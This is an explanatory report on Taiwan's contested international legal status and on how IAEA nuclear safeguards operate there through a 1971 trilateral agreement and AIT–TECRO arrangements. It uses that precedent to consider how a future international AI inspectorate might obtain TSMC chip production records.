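# How Taiwan supplies information to international bodies, and how an AI inspectorate could receive it

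## Taiwan's legal position and why AI inspectors would need its records

Taiwan, formally the Republic of China, is a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people. The People's Republic of China, governed from Beijing, claims the island but has never controlled it. Taiwan has no seat in the United Nations, and most governments do not recognise it as a state. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is based there.

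If states agreed to limit AI and set up an international AI inspectorate to check compliance, it would want to know how many AI chips TSMC had made and who had received them. How it could formally obtain that information from Taiwan is an open question, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offers a precedent. Its inspectors, who check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, already work in Taiwan under a 1971 agreement to which the United States is also a party.

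### How Taipei lost China's seat

The Republic of China was a founding member of the UN in 1945 and held one of the five permanent seats on the Security Council. Four years later, the Communists won the civil war and proclaimed the People's Republic, and the Republic of China's government retreated to Taiwan. It kept China's UN seat for another 22 years, with American backing.

That ended on the evening of 25 October 1971, in a series of votes recorded in the UN General Assembly's official record, *1976th Plenary Meeting*. The United States first asked the Assembly to class any loss of representation by Taipei as an "important question", which under the UN Charter needs a two-thirds majority. The Assembly refused by 59 votes to 55, with 15 abstentions. George H. W. Bush, then the American ambassador, next tried to remove the clause expelling Taipei's delegates, so that Beijing could join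 without Taipei having to leave. The Assembly's president ruled that the amendment came too late, and the members decided by 61 votes to 51 not to vote on the clause separately. Taipei's delegate announced that the delegation would take no further part. The Assembly then adopted the whole text, now known as Resolution 2758, by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions. An American-backed draft that would have seated both governments never came to a vote.

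The resolution received 76 of 111 votes, slightly more than the two-thirds majority that Washington had tried and failed to require. Some delegations may have backed it only once they saw how the voting was going, as Tunisia's openly did.

The next day the Secretary-General cabled the text to the head of every organisation in the UN system, including the IAEA, and reminded them of an earlier recommendation to take the Assembly's attitude on such questions into account. *Representation of China Within the United Nations System* (1972), a collection of documents from the American Society of International Law, records the episode. Tiezzi, in *Taiwan and the UN*, counts 16 requests from Taipei to return to the UN between 1993 and 2008, all of which the UN rejected. The first sought full membership, and the last sought participation in unspecified UN "activities".

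### What Resolution 2758 settles

In the resolution, the UN General Assembly (1971) restored "all its rights" to the People's Republic, recognised Beijing's delegates as the only ones entitled to speak for China at the UN, and expelled "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", then president in Taipei, from the UN and its related organisations. The text does not contain the word "Taiwan" or define China's territory.

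Beijing holds that the omission proves nothing. *China's Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, bases its argument on succession. It says that China joined the UN in 1945, and that in 1949 a new government replaced the old one within the same state, whose territory did not change. In 1971 the Assembly therefore had to decide only who represented that state, and its representative speaks for all of it, including Taiwan. On this view, the drafters could not have named "the Republic of China" or "the Taiwan authorities" in the expulsion clause, because either phrase would have conceded that a second entity with some claim to a seat existed. The ministry also points out that UN documents have since called the island "Taiwan, Province of China", that the UN's own lawyers have written that it has no separate status,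 and that 183 countries have diplomatic relations with Beijing.

Those who reject this reading agree that the Assembly was deciding who represented an existing member, but argue that this did not settle who owns Taiwan. Some delegates made the same distinction at the time. Tunisia's delegate told the Assembly that if Taipei had to vacate China's seat, this should not prejudge the future of Formosa (the older name for Taiwan), which might one day want representation of its own. Tunisia then voted for the resolution, so it is hard to interpret all 76 votes in favour as support for Beijing's sovereignty over Taiwan.

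Several governments and parliaments have since taken this side. The Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan and the International Community* (2025) quotes a finding, enacted by the US Congress, that the resolution neither deals with the representation of Taiwan's people nor gives Beijing the right to represent them. In March 2025 the State Department added that the resolution does not rule out Taiwan's "meaningful participation" in the UN system. Parliaments in Australia, Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, among others, have passed motions against Beijing's interpretation since 2024. Taiwan's foreign ministry reads the resolution the same way and, according to Taiwan Today's *Taiwan denounces China for distorting UN Resolution 2758* (2025), also regards the position paper as an attempt to create a legal basis for invasion.

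The wording of Resolution 2758 and the Assembly's debate on it seem to favor the narrower reading. Writing as China's ambassador to Canada, Wang (2025) says in *UN General Assembly Resolution 2758 Brooks No Distortion or Challenge* that the Assembly "overwhelmingly rejected" the proposals for dual representation before it adopted the resolution. The minutes show no vote on the dual-representation draft, and China's foreign ministry acknowledges that there wasn't one.

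But winning the argument about 1971 gets Taipei very little inside the UN today. In 2007 Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, affirmed that the UN regarded Taiwan as an integral part of the People's Republic, and according to Tiezzi this has been official UN policy ever since. The United States objected that year in a "non-paper", an unofficial diplomatic note. In *The Distortion of UN Resolution 2758 to Limit Taiwan's Access*, Drun and Glaser (2022) summarise the US position as that Taiwan's status is not yet determined.

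Beijing also claims a veto over Taiwan's participation. China's Permanent Mission to the UN told the Secretary-General, in its *Letter dated 29 September 2025 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2025), that Taiwan may not join organisations or treaty bodies that accept only sovereign states, and may not take part in their activities without the consent of the central government. Bodies outside the UN have sometimes followed Beijing's position. The Central American Parliament cited Resolution 2758 when it expelled Taiwan as a permanent observer in August 2023, according to the text of a resolution before the US Congress. An AI inspectorate founded within the UN system would probably inherit the Secretariat's terminology and Beijing's claimed veto, however lawyers elsewhere interpreted Resolution 2758.

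### The one-China principle and the one-China policy

The one-China principle is Beijing's position that there is one China, that Taiwan is part of it, and that the People's Republic is China's sole legal government. The similarly named one-China policy is the position of the United States and some other countries, which recognise Beijing as China's government without endorsing its claim to Taiwan.

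When the United States established diplomatic relations with Beijing on 1 January 1979, it "recognized" the People's Republic as the sole legitimate government of China but only "acknowledged" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. *Taiwan* (Dumbaugh 1998), a collection of the basic texts, also sets out the assurances that Washington gave Taipei in 1982, including one that it would not become involved in determining Taiwan's sovereignty. The United States still takes no position on who is sovereign over Taiwan, and it does not recognise Taiwan as a sovereign state.

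Ambassador Wang argues that the one-China principle and a one-China policy are the same in essence, and that a government that accepts "one China" may have no official contact of any kind with Taiwan. In practice, states have more contact with Taiwan than this view allows. In August 2025 the Congressional Research Service counted a dozen countries that still recognised Taipei diplomatically, and Taiwan also kept unofficial offices in 58 UN member states. It is a full member of the World Trade Organization and the Asian Development Bank, though under other names.

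Under American law, the United States supports Taiwan's membership in international organisations that do not require members to be states. For other organisations, it supports observer status or some looser form of participation. If the founders of an AI inspectorate opened membership only to states, full membership for Taiwan would therefore go beyond even what the United States says it supports.

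### AIT and TECRO

The United States broke off diplomatic relations with Taipei in 1979 but still wanted to trade with Taiwan, sell it arms and make agreements with it. Congress set out how it could do so in the Taiwan Relations Act of April that year, which Dumbaugh reprints.

The American side acts through the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT), a non-profit corporation under the laws of the District of Columbia. Section 6 of the Act requires any agreement between a US agency and Taiwan to go through AIT, which signs, performs and enforces it as the President directs. Under Section 10, when American law calls for an assurance or undertaking from Taiwan, the United States accepts it from "an instrumentality established by Taiwan" if the President has determined that this body has authority under Taiwan's law to give it. The Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO) now fills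 that role. Officials of the two governments can therefore settle the terms of an agreement, AIT and TECRO can sign it, and each government can carry it out through its ordinary departments, without either signature amounting to diplomatic recognition.

Congress ensured that such arrangements would have legal force in the United States. Under section 4 of the Taiwan Relations Act, references in American statutes to foreign countries, states or governments include Taiwan. The section also approves the continuation of treaties and other agreements between the two governments that were in force at the end of 1978.

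All of this rests on American law, however, and binds the United States. The Taiwan Relations Act gives no rights to an inspector from Brazil or Kenya. AIT and TECRO could agree that Taipei will send chip records to Washington, but passing those records to an international body and giving it some right to check them would take a further legal step.

### TSMC's share of AI chip production

TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by its customers. Nvidia, for instance, designs AI processors but owns no factory to make them. The foundry builds circuits on a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. An AI processor die needs very fast access to memory, so in the next step, advanced packaging, the manufacturer joins processor dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory into one finished chip. TSMC calls its process for this CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on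 substrate".

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic, the class of chip that includes AI processors, and dominates the packaging of frontier AI chips, where no current alternative has comparable scale or yield (the proportion of chips that work). The rest of the supply chain is also concentrated. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Because TSMC has plants outside Taiwan, Taipei's jurisdiction does not cover every wafer the company makes.

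### What an AI inspectorate would do

No AI inspectorate exists as of December 2026. Researchers have described in some detail what one might do, and one published draft agreement mentions Taiwan. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors where chips are running, and seven include a registry of chip locations. Six would track chip production, and three would send inspectors into the fabs, the plants where foundries make chips.

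Through these measures, an inspectorate would have to make sure that monitored data centres broke no rules, that newly made chips went only to monitored places, and that no large stock of older chips was hidden. Taiwan's records are most relevant to the new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking each one from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation, which they think is feasible because so few plants are involved.

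Production records would also help an inspectorate detect hidden chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and could attribute 15.7 million of them to particular companies. The facilities it had identified, in a search aimed only at large sites, housed about 3 million chips, or 15% of the total. An inspectorate would need an independent total to compare with the sum of states' declarations, and the manufacturer's count is the obvious candidate. The comparison would show whether chips were missing, but not where they had gone.

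Senior officials called several times for international oversight of AI in the autumn of 2026, but none of them set out anything so specific. In September the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses in AI development would not solve the problem (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). On 23 November, at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados, he urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he asked the Security Council for common methods to evaluate and verify those risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica,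 *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to pursue the one-year goal.

In a separate appeal on 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said nations should rally behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He was answering questions from a parliamentary committee. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives a transcript in which he reads from a letter by Britain's AI Security Institute, which said that companies were now using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence of this speeding up development. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to reach an agreement in 2027, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).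 Taiwan has no seat in the G20 or at the UN.

An inspectorate made up of states would ordinarily get its information by treaty. Each member would promise to submit declarations, which are formal reports that inspectors may check, and would use its own law to make companies on its territory supply the figures. The usual arrangement does not work for Taiwan. Beijing could sign on behalf of what it calls the whole of China, but it does not govern Taiwan and cannot order TSMC to hand over its records. Taipei can give that order, but most of the states in the inspectorate would not recognise it as a government they could sign a treaty with.

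TSMC might offer its figures voluntarily, but it is a private company under Taiwan's law and could stop whenever it liked or whenever Taiwan's government told it to. Inspectors also could not compare the figures with the wafers in a plant in Hsinchu, where TSMC has its headquarters, unless the government let them in.

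## How nuclear inspections in Taiwan work

Taiwan's government lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities. *Nuclear Safeguards Implementation in Taiwan*, a log from the island's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission, shows 108 person-days of safeguards work between July 2024 and June 2025. Inspectors took inventory of the nuclear material at three power stations and the main nuclear research institute, and made six unannounced visits. About a third of the person-days went to the new dry store for spent fuel at Chinshan, Taiwan's first nuclear power station.

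The inspectors work under the trilateral agreement that the IAEA, the Republic of China and the United States signed on 6 December 1971. The IAEA published its full text as *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972), information circular INFCIRC/158. The agreement applies to the materials, equipment and facilities on a list kept by the IAEA, called the inventory, rather than to nuclear activity in Taiwan as such. Most of the clauses cover how an item is added to the inventory and the parties' obligations to one another while it is listed.

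### How the IAEA took over from American inspectors

In 1955 the United States agreed to supply Taiwan with civil nuclear technology, on condition that Taipei used it only for peaceful purposes and accepted American checks. Both governments wanted the IAEA, founded in 1957, to take over the checks as soon as it could, and on 21 September 1964 they signed a first three-way agreement with it, INFCIRC/72. The 1971 agreement that replaced it is officially titled "Safeguards Transfer Agreement" because the United States was transferring to the IAEA an inspection job it had previously done itself.

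The two agreements are easy to confuse. The Nuclear Safety Commission's *IAEA* page dates INFCIRC/158 to 1964, the date of its predecessor.

The IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees its work, approved the new agreement on 23 February 1971, when Taipei still held China's seat at the UN. The IAEA's Director General, Sigvard Eklund, signed it in Vienna six weeks after the General Assembly expelled Taipei's delegates. The text nevertheless uses the name "Government of the Republic of China" throughout and makes Taipei a full party.

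### What the parties promised

In Section 2, Taipei promises not to use any listed item "in such a way as to further any military purpose". This goes further than a ban on nuclear weapons, since a reactor for a submarine would presumably break it too. In Section 3, the United States makes the same promise about items on its own inventory, which is much narrower. It covers special fissionable material (such as plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium) that the United States receives from Taiwan, together with what Americans produce from it and the facilities that handle it. In Section 4, the IAEA promises to apply safeguards to everything on both lists, to ensure "so far as it is able" that neither government breaks its promise.

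Washington already had its own inspection rights under the 1955 agreement. In Section 6, it agreed to suspend those rights for any item only while that item is on Taiwan's inventory. Under Section 7, an item automatically drops off the inventory if the Board determines, for whatever reason, that the IAEA cannot ensure that the item is not serving a military purpose.

The suspension of American inspection rights lasts only while an item is on the list, so once the item comes off, the United States can inspect it again without negotiating anything new. No clause states this outright, but the two sections together imply it. The IAEA may also give Washington, on request, the information it holds about the item. Taipei therefore had little to gain by obstructing the IAEA's inspectors, because American inspectors could replace them. The words "for any other reason" also seem broad enough to cover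 a case in which politics, rather than Taipei, made the IAEA's work impossible.

Section 23 sets out the procedure for a breach. The Board first calls on the government concerned to correct the breach "forthwith", and makes whatever reports it thinks appropriate. If the government does not fully do so within a reasonable time, the Board can use the measures the IAEA's Statute provides for such cases. The IAEA is also released from its duty to apply safeguards for as long as the Board finds that it cannot apply them effectively, and Section 7 then applies. The IAEA must promptly tell both governments of any such finding, so Washington is entitled to hear of a case against Taipei.

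Section 29 lets any party take a dispute over the agreement's meaning to arbitration. Taipei, Washington and the IAEA would each name an arbitrator, and if one of them failed to do so, another could ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make the appointment. Section 30 allows the Board to give its decisions immediate effect while a dispute is pending, so a party could not use arbitration to gain time.

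### The inspectors' legal protection

The IAEA's ordinary rules govern how its inspectors work in Taiwan. Section 22 gives the IAEA the right to request information and carry out inspections under its general safeguards document of the 1960s, and leaves the practical details to "subsidiary arrangements" with each government. Section 24 applies most of the IAEA's standing rules for inspectors, which date from 1961.

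Section 25 of the trilateral agreement obliges Taipei to apply the relevant provisions of the IAEA's agreement on privileges and immunities to inspectors in Taiwan and to any IAEA property they use. In most countries, inspectors have this protection because the host state has accepted the privileges and immunities agreement itself. Because Taipei's obligation comes from the trilateral agreement, an inspector's immunity does not depend on whether the inspector's home country recognises Taipei. Section 28 requires that the IAEA and its inspectors have the same liability cover as Taiwan's own nationals if there is a nuclear accident.

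### How an item gets onto the inventory

Section 10 requires the IAEA to keep an inventory for each government, in three categories. The first category of Taiwan's inventory lists the equipment, facilities and material that came from the United States under the cooperation agreement, and any plutonium or other special fissionable material that Taiwan produces with them. The second lists facilities only while they contain something from the first. The third lists material that the IAEA has exempted from safeguards, or on which it has suspended them.

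These rules extend coverage from American items to the items used with them. If Taiwan loads American fuel into a reactor from another country, that reactor belongs in the second category for as long as the fuel is inside. If it loads fuel from another country into an American reactor, the fuel belongs in the first category. Taiwan could have kept its work off the list entirely only by building a chain of reactors, fuel and laboratories that contained no American items.

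Section 9 requires the two governments to jointly notify the IAEA of any transfer from the United States to Taiwan under the cooperation agreement. For other equipment and facilities that belong on the list, only the government concerned must notify the IAEA. Joint notification is itself a safeguard because the supplier and the recipient both attest to the same account of a shipment, so the recipient could not conceal a delivery without the supplier's help.

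### A fuel shipment from the United States

Suppose that an American manufacturer ships fresh fuel to Maanshan, a power station in southern Taiwan, and that it arrives on 1 July.

Before the ship docks, AIT and TECRO must both have consented in writing to the fuel's entry, under a newer agreement between them described below. Taiwan's regulator must also have issued a permit under domestic law. For large quantities, the two governments must also give the IAEA as much advance notice as they can. In one case in the Nuclear Safety Commission's *2024 Annual Report*, the state-run Taiwan Power Company applied in May 2024 to import fuel for Maanshan, and the fuel reached the plant in July. The regulator's inspectors watched the transport throughout.

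The first deadline in the trilateral agreement comes after arrival. Section 11 normally allows two weeks for the joint notification, so the IAEA should have it by 15 July. The notification gives the fuel's nuclear and chemical composition, its physical form and its quantity, as well as the dates of shipment and receipt and the identity of the sender and the recipient. (The rules are looser for small shipments of source material, such as natural uranium. The governments can report shipments of up to one metric ton at intervals of up to three months.)

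The IAEA then has 30 days, until 14 August, to tell both governments either that the fuel is on Taiwan's inventory or that it cannot apply safeguards to it. If it cannot, it may also say when, or under what conditions, it could. By the deadline, the fuel will have been in Taiwan for up to six weeks without being listed. The United States can still inspect it until the IAEA lists it, because Section 6 suspends American rights only for listed items.

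Once the reactor is running, some of the uranium in the fuel turns into plutonium. Taipei has to include the amount in its regular reports to the IAEA, but the plutonium counts as listed as soon as it forms, even before it is reported. The IAEA can check Taipei's calculation, and if the two disagree, the IAEA's figure applies until the parties settle the matter. Taipei may move the fuel to another facility only if the IAEA has accepted that facility, and to a third country only if suitable safeguards will apply there.

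The IAEA sends both governments copies of both inventories every twelve months, and either government can request an extra set with two weeks' notice. Washington can then check the IAEA's list against its export records, and Taipei can check it against its import records.

How often this will happen depends on Taiwan's energy policy. In December 2025 Focus Taiwan reported that Taiwan Power was expected to submit plans by March 2026 for restarting the Maanshan and Kuosheng stations.

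### Why the agreement outlasted American recognition

Under Section 33, the trilateral agreement lasts as long as the cooperation agreement between Washington and Taipei, though any of the three parties can end it sooner by giving six months' notice. The one exception is special fissionable material that Taiwan has produced or that has gone from Taiwan to the United States, which the agreement continues to cover until the IAEA has ended safeguards on it in the ordinary way. A party therefore could not release Taiwan's plutonium from safeguards just by giving six months' notice.

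This arrangement looked precarious when the United States stopped recognising the government in Taipei on 1 January 1979, because the inspections depended on an agreement between the two governments.

Section 4(c) of the Taiwan Relations Act kept the United States' existing agreements with Taipei in force after American recognition ended. The section, as given in Dumbaugh, extends to "multilateral conventions", so it covered the trilateral agreement as well as the cooperation agreement. Section 4(b)(5) barred American agencies from using the loss of recognition as grounds to refuse or revoke a licence for nuclear exports to Taiwan. Without that clause, Taiwan might have lost its supply of nuclear fuel even though the agreements remained in force.

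An American statute could not bind the IAEA, however. The IAEA could have given six months' notice at any time since 1979, but it has kept inspecting despite Beijing's objections. Section 4(c) is why the United States regards the agreement as valid, but the agreement also depends on the IAEA continuing to apply it.

The cooperation agreement has been replaced twice. Washington and Taipei signed a replacement for the 1955 version on 4 April 1972 and amended it in 1974. This did not end the trilateral agreement, because Section 1(c) defines the cooperation agreement to include "a new superseding agreement". By the time the 1972 version needed a successor, the two governments could no longer sign one with each other, so AIT and TECRO signed it on 20 December 2013. The Nuclear Safety Commission's *Taiwan-U.S.* page gives its date of entry into force as 22 June 2014.

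### The 2014 agreement between AIT and TECRO

In January 2014 the White House sent the new agreement to Congress with a State Department assessment. The drafters avoided any suggestion that Taiwan was a state. The text refers to "the authorities represented by TECRO" where a treaty would normally name a government, and the words "Government of the Republic of China" appear only in the titles of older agreements. The "designated representatives" who do the practical work are ordinary government bodies, namely five American departments and agencies and Taiwan's nuclear regulator.

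In the opening recitals, AIT and TECRO recognise that the 1972 cooperation agreement and the trilateral agreement have both "continued in force according to their terms", in accordance with section 4(c) of the Taiwan Relations Act. They also note that the IAEA continues to apply safeguards. TECRO thus accepted, on Taipei's behalf, a legal position that had until then rested on an American statute.

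In Article 15 of the 2014 agreement, AIT and TECRO agree to treat it as "a new superseding agreement for cooperation" under Section 1(c) of the trilateral agreement. Section 1(c) does not specify who has to sign the superseding agreement, which presumably helped, since neither AIT nor TECRO is a government. The IAEA did not sign the 2014 agreement, so strictly speaking this is an understanding between two of the three parties.

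The new agreement has no end date, and either side can terminate it with a year's notice. The trilateral agreement can therefore also run indefinitely, although any of its three parties can still exit with six months' notice.

Article 7 commits Taiwan to having no enrichment or reprocessing facilities and doing no work of either kind. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium, and reprocessing separates plutonium from spent fuel. Power companies use both, but they are also the two main ways to make material for a bomb. Taiwan's nuclear research institute once had a small reprocessing facility, and Taiwan's nuclear work in the 1970s and 1980s raised suspicions of a weapons programme. The ban covers TECRO, the authorities it represents and anyone in Taiwan who acts with their knowledge.

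Taiwan Power still wanted the option of having its spent fuel reprocessed abroad because the storage pools at two of its plants were filling up. Under the agreement, the United States consents in advance to shipments to France, but the recovered plutonium can return to Taiwan only if AIT and TECRO both agree in writing.

As supplier, the United States can enforce all this. It may stop cooperating and demand the return of the material and equipment it has supplied if Taiwan detonates a nuclear device, seriously breaches the main non-proliferation articles, or ends or seriously violates a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It must pay fair market value for whatever it takes back.

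The agreement also sets out in detail what would happen if the IAEA stopped inspecting, which Sections 6 and 7 of the trilateral agreement only imply. Under Article 10, AIT and TECRO would have to consult and immediately make equivalent arrangements, either with the IAEA or solely between themselves. Until they agreed that such arrangements met the need, AIT could review the design of facilities, require records and reports, and choose inspectors with access to "all places and data necessary" to account for the material. The inspectors would need TECRO's approval, which it could not unreasonably withhold.

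### Taiwan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1970 the Republic of China ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which all but five states renounce nuclear weapons. A year later it lost China's seat at the UN. When Beijing eventually ratified the treaty, it called Taipei's ratification "illegal".

The State Department considers Taiwan still bound by the treaty in the same way as a state without nuclear weapons. Taipei has committed itself to keep complying, and the Nuclear Safety Commission's *Introduction* to its international work confirms that commitment. A government that shares Beijing's view would have to regard Taiwan's compliance as voluntary. The disagreement has had little effect on inspections, because they are based on the trilateral agreement, not the treaty.

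The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, which they normally do by signing a comprehensive agreement with the IAEA. Taipei's status changed before it could conclude one. This left a legal gap, because the two agreements it did have each covered only particular items.

### How a list came to cover the whole programme

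One of the two agreements was the trilateral agreement. The other, INFCIRC/133, is two years older and does not include the United States as a party. It entered into force on 13 October 1969, according to the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement* (1969), and applies to the Taiwan Research Reactor, which Taipei was planning to buy from a Canadian supplier. The request for safeguards also covered the associated research facilities, the fuel and the heavy water.

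The IAEA kept applying INFCIRC/133, the safeguards agreement for the Taiwan Research Reactor, after 1971, even though Taipei was the only other party. The Nuclear Safety Commission's *Welcoming the Year of the Horse* (2026) reports that the reactor is now being dismantled. Inspectors were still visiting it in May 2025, according to the commission's log.

Neither agreement clearly covered uranium from Australia or enrichment work done in Europe. The supplier countries were obliged to ensure that safeguards applied to their exports, and after 1971 they had no way to arrange that with Taipei. Only the United States had an agreement that let it trade directly with Taiwan.

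By the early 1980s, the United States had decided to let other countries' supplies to Taiwan count as American ones rather than keep the market to itself. If a Canadian company sold uranium to Taiwan, for example, the IAEA would receive a report of it as a transfer from the United States, even if the uranium had never been there. The United States made arrangements of this kind with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. It attached conditions, partly to keep foreign firms from using its agreement to undercut American ones. A more recent administrative arrangement between AIT and TECRO sets out how they report uranium from third parties.

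Taipei then accepted that everything nuclear in Taiwan would count as American, whatever its origin. The State Department calls the result "de facto full scope safeguards". It also acknowledged that the legal basis was weak, because before 2014 Taipei had no apparent obligation to accept safeguards on everything, other than the duties it believed it had under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

One aim of the 2014 agreement was to close that gap. Article 10 makes IAEA safeguards on all nuclear activities in Taiwan a condition of cooperation. Under an annexed minute, all nuclear material and equipment already in Taiwan became subject to the agreement on the day it entered into force, "as though" transferred under it. Nobody may bring in or produce more without the written consent of both AIT and TECRO, and anything they approve also becomes subject to the agreement.

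The 1971 trilateral agreement thus came to cover Taiwan's whole nuclear programme, though no one rewrote it. But Taiwan's legal duty to accept such wide coverage is to the United States, under the 2014 agreement between TECRO and AIT. The IAEA is not a party to that agreement, so it could not invoke it against Taipei. If Washington and Taipei ended their nuclear cooperation, the legal basis for inspecting the whole programme would be much weaker.

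### The Additional Protocol and the liaison expert in Vienna

A list of declared items does little to help inspectors find what a government builds in secret, so the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol. It gives inspectors more information and access to more places, including some that hold no declared nuclear material. A state normally signs its own protocol with the IAEA and brings it into force. The State Department observes that Taiwan cannot do this.

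The IAEA and Taiwan extended the agency's access through an exchange of letters, without a new treaty or a ceremony at which they would have had to decide what to call Taiwan. On 25 March 1998 Bruno Pellaud, the IAEA's head of safeguards, wrote to the chairman of Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council, as the regulator was then called, and proposed to apply the protocol's measures in Taiwan. The chairman accepted in a letter dated 26 June.

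According to the State Department, Taiwan's nuclear programme was the first significant one to accept the measures. More than a quarter of a century later, in June 2025, 47 states with safeguards agreements still had no protocol in force. Inspectors use the extra access in Taiwan. The regulator logged three such visits in the year to June 2025, two to the research institute and one to a university with a small reactor. The chairman had accepted the measures by letter, and the 2014 agreement made them an obligation to the United States.

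Taiwan has no delegation at the IAEA, but since 1995 its regulator has posted a nuclear expert to the Taipei Economic and Cultural Office in Austria, Taiwan's unofficial mission in Vienna, to act as liaison with the agency. The cooperation includes technical exchanges and coordinating inspections, both routine and unannounced.

### What the IAEA concludes each year

Each year the IAEA publishes a conclusion about most of the states where it applies safeguards (175 out of 190 for 2024). The strongest, called the "broader conclusion", is that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. To reach it, the IAEA has to be satisfied that the state has not diverted declared material and has no undeclared material or activity. For 2024, the IAEA reached the broader conclusion for 75 states. For 92 others with comprehensive agreements, it concluded only that the declared material remained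 in peaceful use.

Like Taiwan, India, Israel and Pakistan have safeguards agreements that cover particular items. The IAEA's conclusion for those three countries extends only to the items under safeguards, but its conclusion for Taiwan covers all nuclear material. By 2014 the IAEA had repeatedly concluded that all nuclear material in Taiwan remained in peaceful activities, having found no sign of diversion or undeclared work. In a presentation on its work in 2025, the Nuclear Safety Commission counted 19 such conclusions in a row, so the first was for 2006 if the latest was for 2024.

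The difference comes from the additions to the trilateral agreement. Everything in Taiwan is on the list and inspectors also have the protocol's wider access, so the IAEA can look for the same things there as in a state with a comprehensive agreement and a protocol.

### How the IAEA names Taiwan

The IAEA does not include Taiwan in its count of states. Its 2024 total of 190 consists of 182 states with comprehensive agreements, the three with agreements on particular items, and the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

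*Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards*, an August 2025 report by the IAEA's Director General, gives the number of states with safeguards agreements in force as 191. A footnote to the figure reads, in full, "And Taiwan, China." The next footnote states that the names and numbers in the report imply no opinion about the legal status of any country or territory, or of its authorities.

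## How the nuclear arrangement survived Beijing's objections and what it caught

The trilateral agreement took effect when it was signed on 6 December 1971, according to the Monthly Catalog, the US government's index of its own publications. Three days later, on 9 December, the IAEA's Board of Governors adopted a Romanian resolution that recognised the People's Republic as China's representative in the agency, and Taipei lost its place.

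Taipei also lost a seat on the Board. The IAEA's *Election of Members to the Board of Governors* (1971) shows that on 27 September the agency's members had elected "China", which then meant Taipei, to a term that ran until 1973.

### What the Board's resolution meant for inspections

The resolution settled who could speak for China in Vienna. It seems not to have mentioned the IAEA's existing safeguards agreements with Taipei, because diplomats and officials spent much of 1972 arguing about whether the resolution affected those agreements. Romania held that inspections in Taiwan would violate the resolution. The IAEA's lawyers thought that it did not affect existing agreements.

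Most of the evidence for this argument comes from secret telegrams that Romania's embassy in Vienna sent home during 1972. The Wilson Center, an American research institute, has published them in English. They give only Romania's version of events, sometimes at second hand, and Romania had proposed the resolution. An American cable from June 1972 supports part of their account, including the timing of the inspection.

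In March, the Romanian Embassy in Vienna (1972) reported that the IAEA's Secretariat, its permanent staff, had waited until after a Board meeting on 29 February to distribute the text of the trilateral agreement. The embassy believed the staff wanted to keep the Board from debating inspections, and that the United States had pressed them to publish it. According to the agency's legal department, agreements that predated the December resolution remained valid unless the Board decided otherwise. If no government objected once the text appeared, the Secretariat would conclude it could send inspectors.

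This reasoning put the burden on the objectors, who needed a majority on the Board to stop the inspections, while the Secretariat could continue them without asking anyone. It may also have avoided a defeat. The June cable, the U.S. Department of State's *Nuclear Safeguards in ROC* (1972), shows that American diplomats in Vienna were unsure how long the agreements could last if challenged, because they could not count on a majority.

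By April the Secretariat had added to its case. The Romanian Embassy in Vienna reported that the Secretariat believed it had a duty to apply safeguards "from which it has not been relieved". The staff also argued that Taiwan had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that a ban on inspections would endanger security in the Far East. John Hall, the American deputy director general, and Rudolf Rometsch, the inspector general, wanted the inspections to continue. The Japanese head of the legal department said his government regarded an end to inspections as a threat to Japan's security.

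Eklund, the Director General, was more divided. The embassy had said in March that he generally favoured breaking off ties with Taipei's representatives. He now wanted to go to Beijing to discuss the inspections and China's participation in the IAEA. The Secretariat was willing to inspect quietly and give Beijing all the details.

The head of safeguards operations told the Romanian Embassy in Vienna that, as of September, Eklund would feel obliged to send inspectors that autumn unless the Board or the General Conference, the annual meeting of all members, cancelled the agreements. Neither body did, and the Secretariat scheduled the inspection for 23–25 October.

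Canada had asked for the visit because it was supplying the Taiwan Research Reactor, which was still under construction. The inspector, Lewis Solem, also planned to check equipment that the United States had delivered earlier, so the trip seems to have served both of the IAEA's agreements in Taiwan, the one for the research reactor and the trilateral one. The Romanian Embassy in Vienna complained that the Secretariat was using the absence of a ban as a "pretext".

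After the inspection, the head of safeguards operations told the Romanian Embassy in Vienna that "nothing worrying" had come up, but warned that within two or three years the reactor could give Taiwan 10 to 15 kilograms of plutonium a year. The Secretariat expected to return around mid-1973. The embassy called this the IAEA's first inspection in Taiwan, but the agency had been party to a safeguards agreement there since 1964, so the embassy may have meant the first at this reactor.

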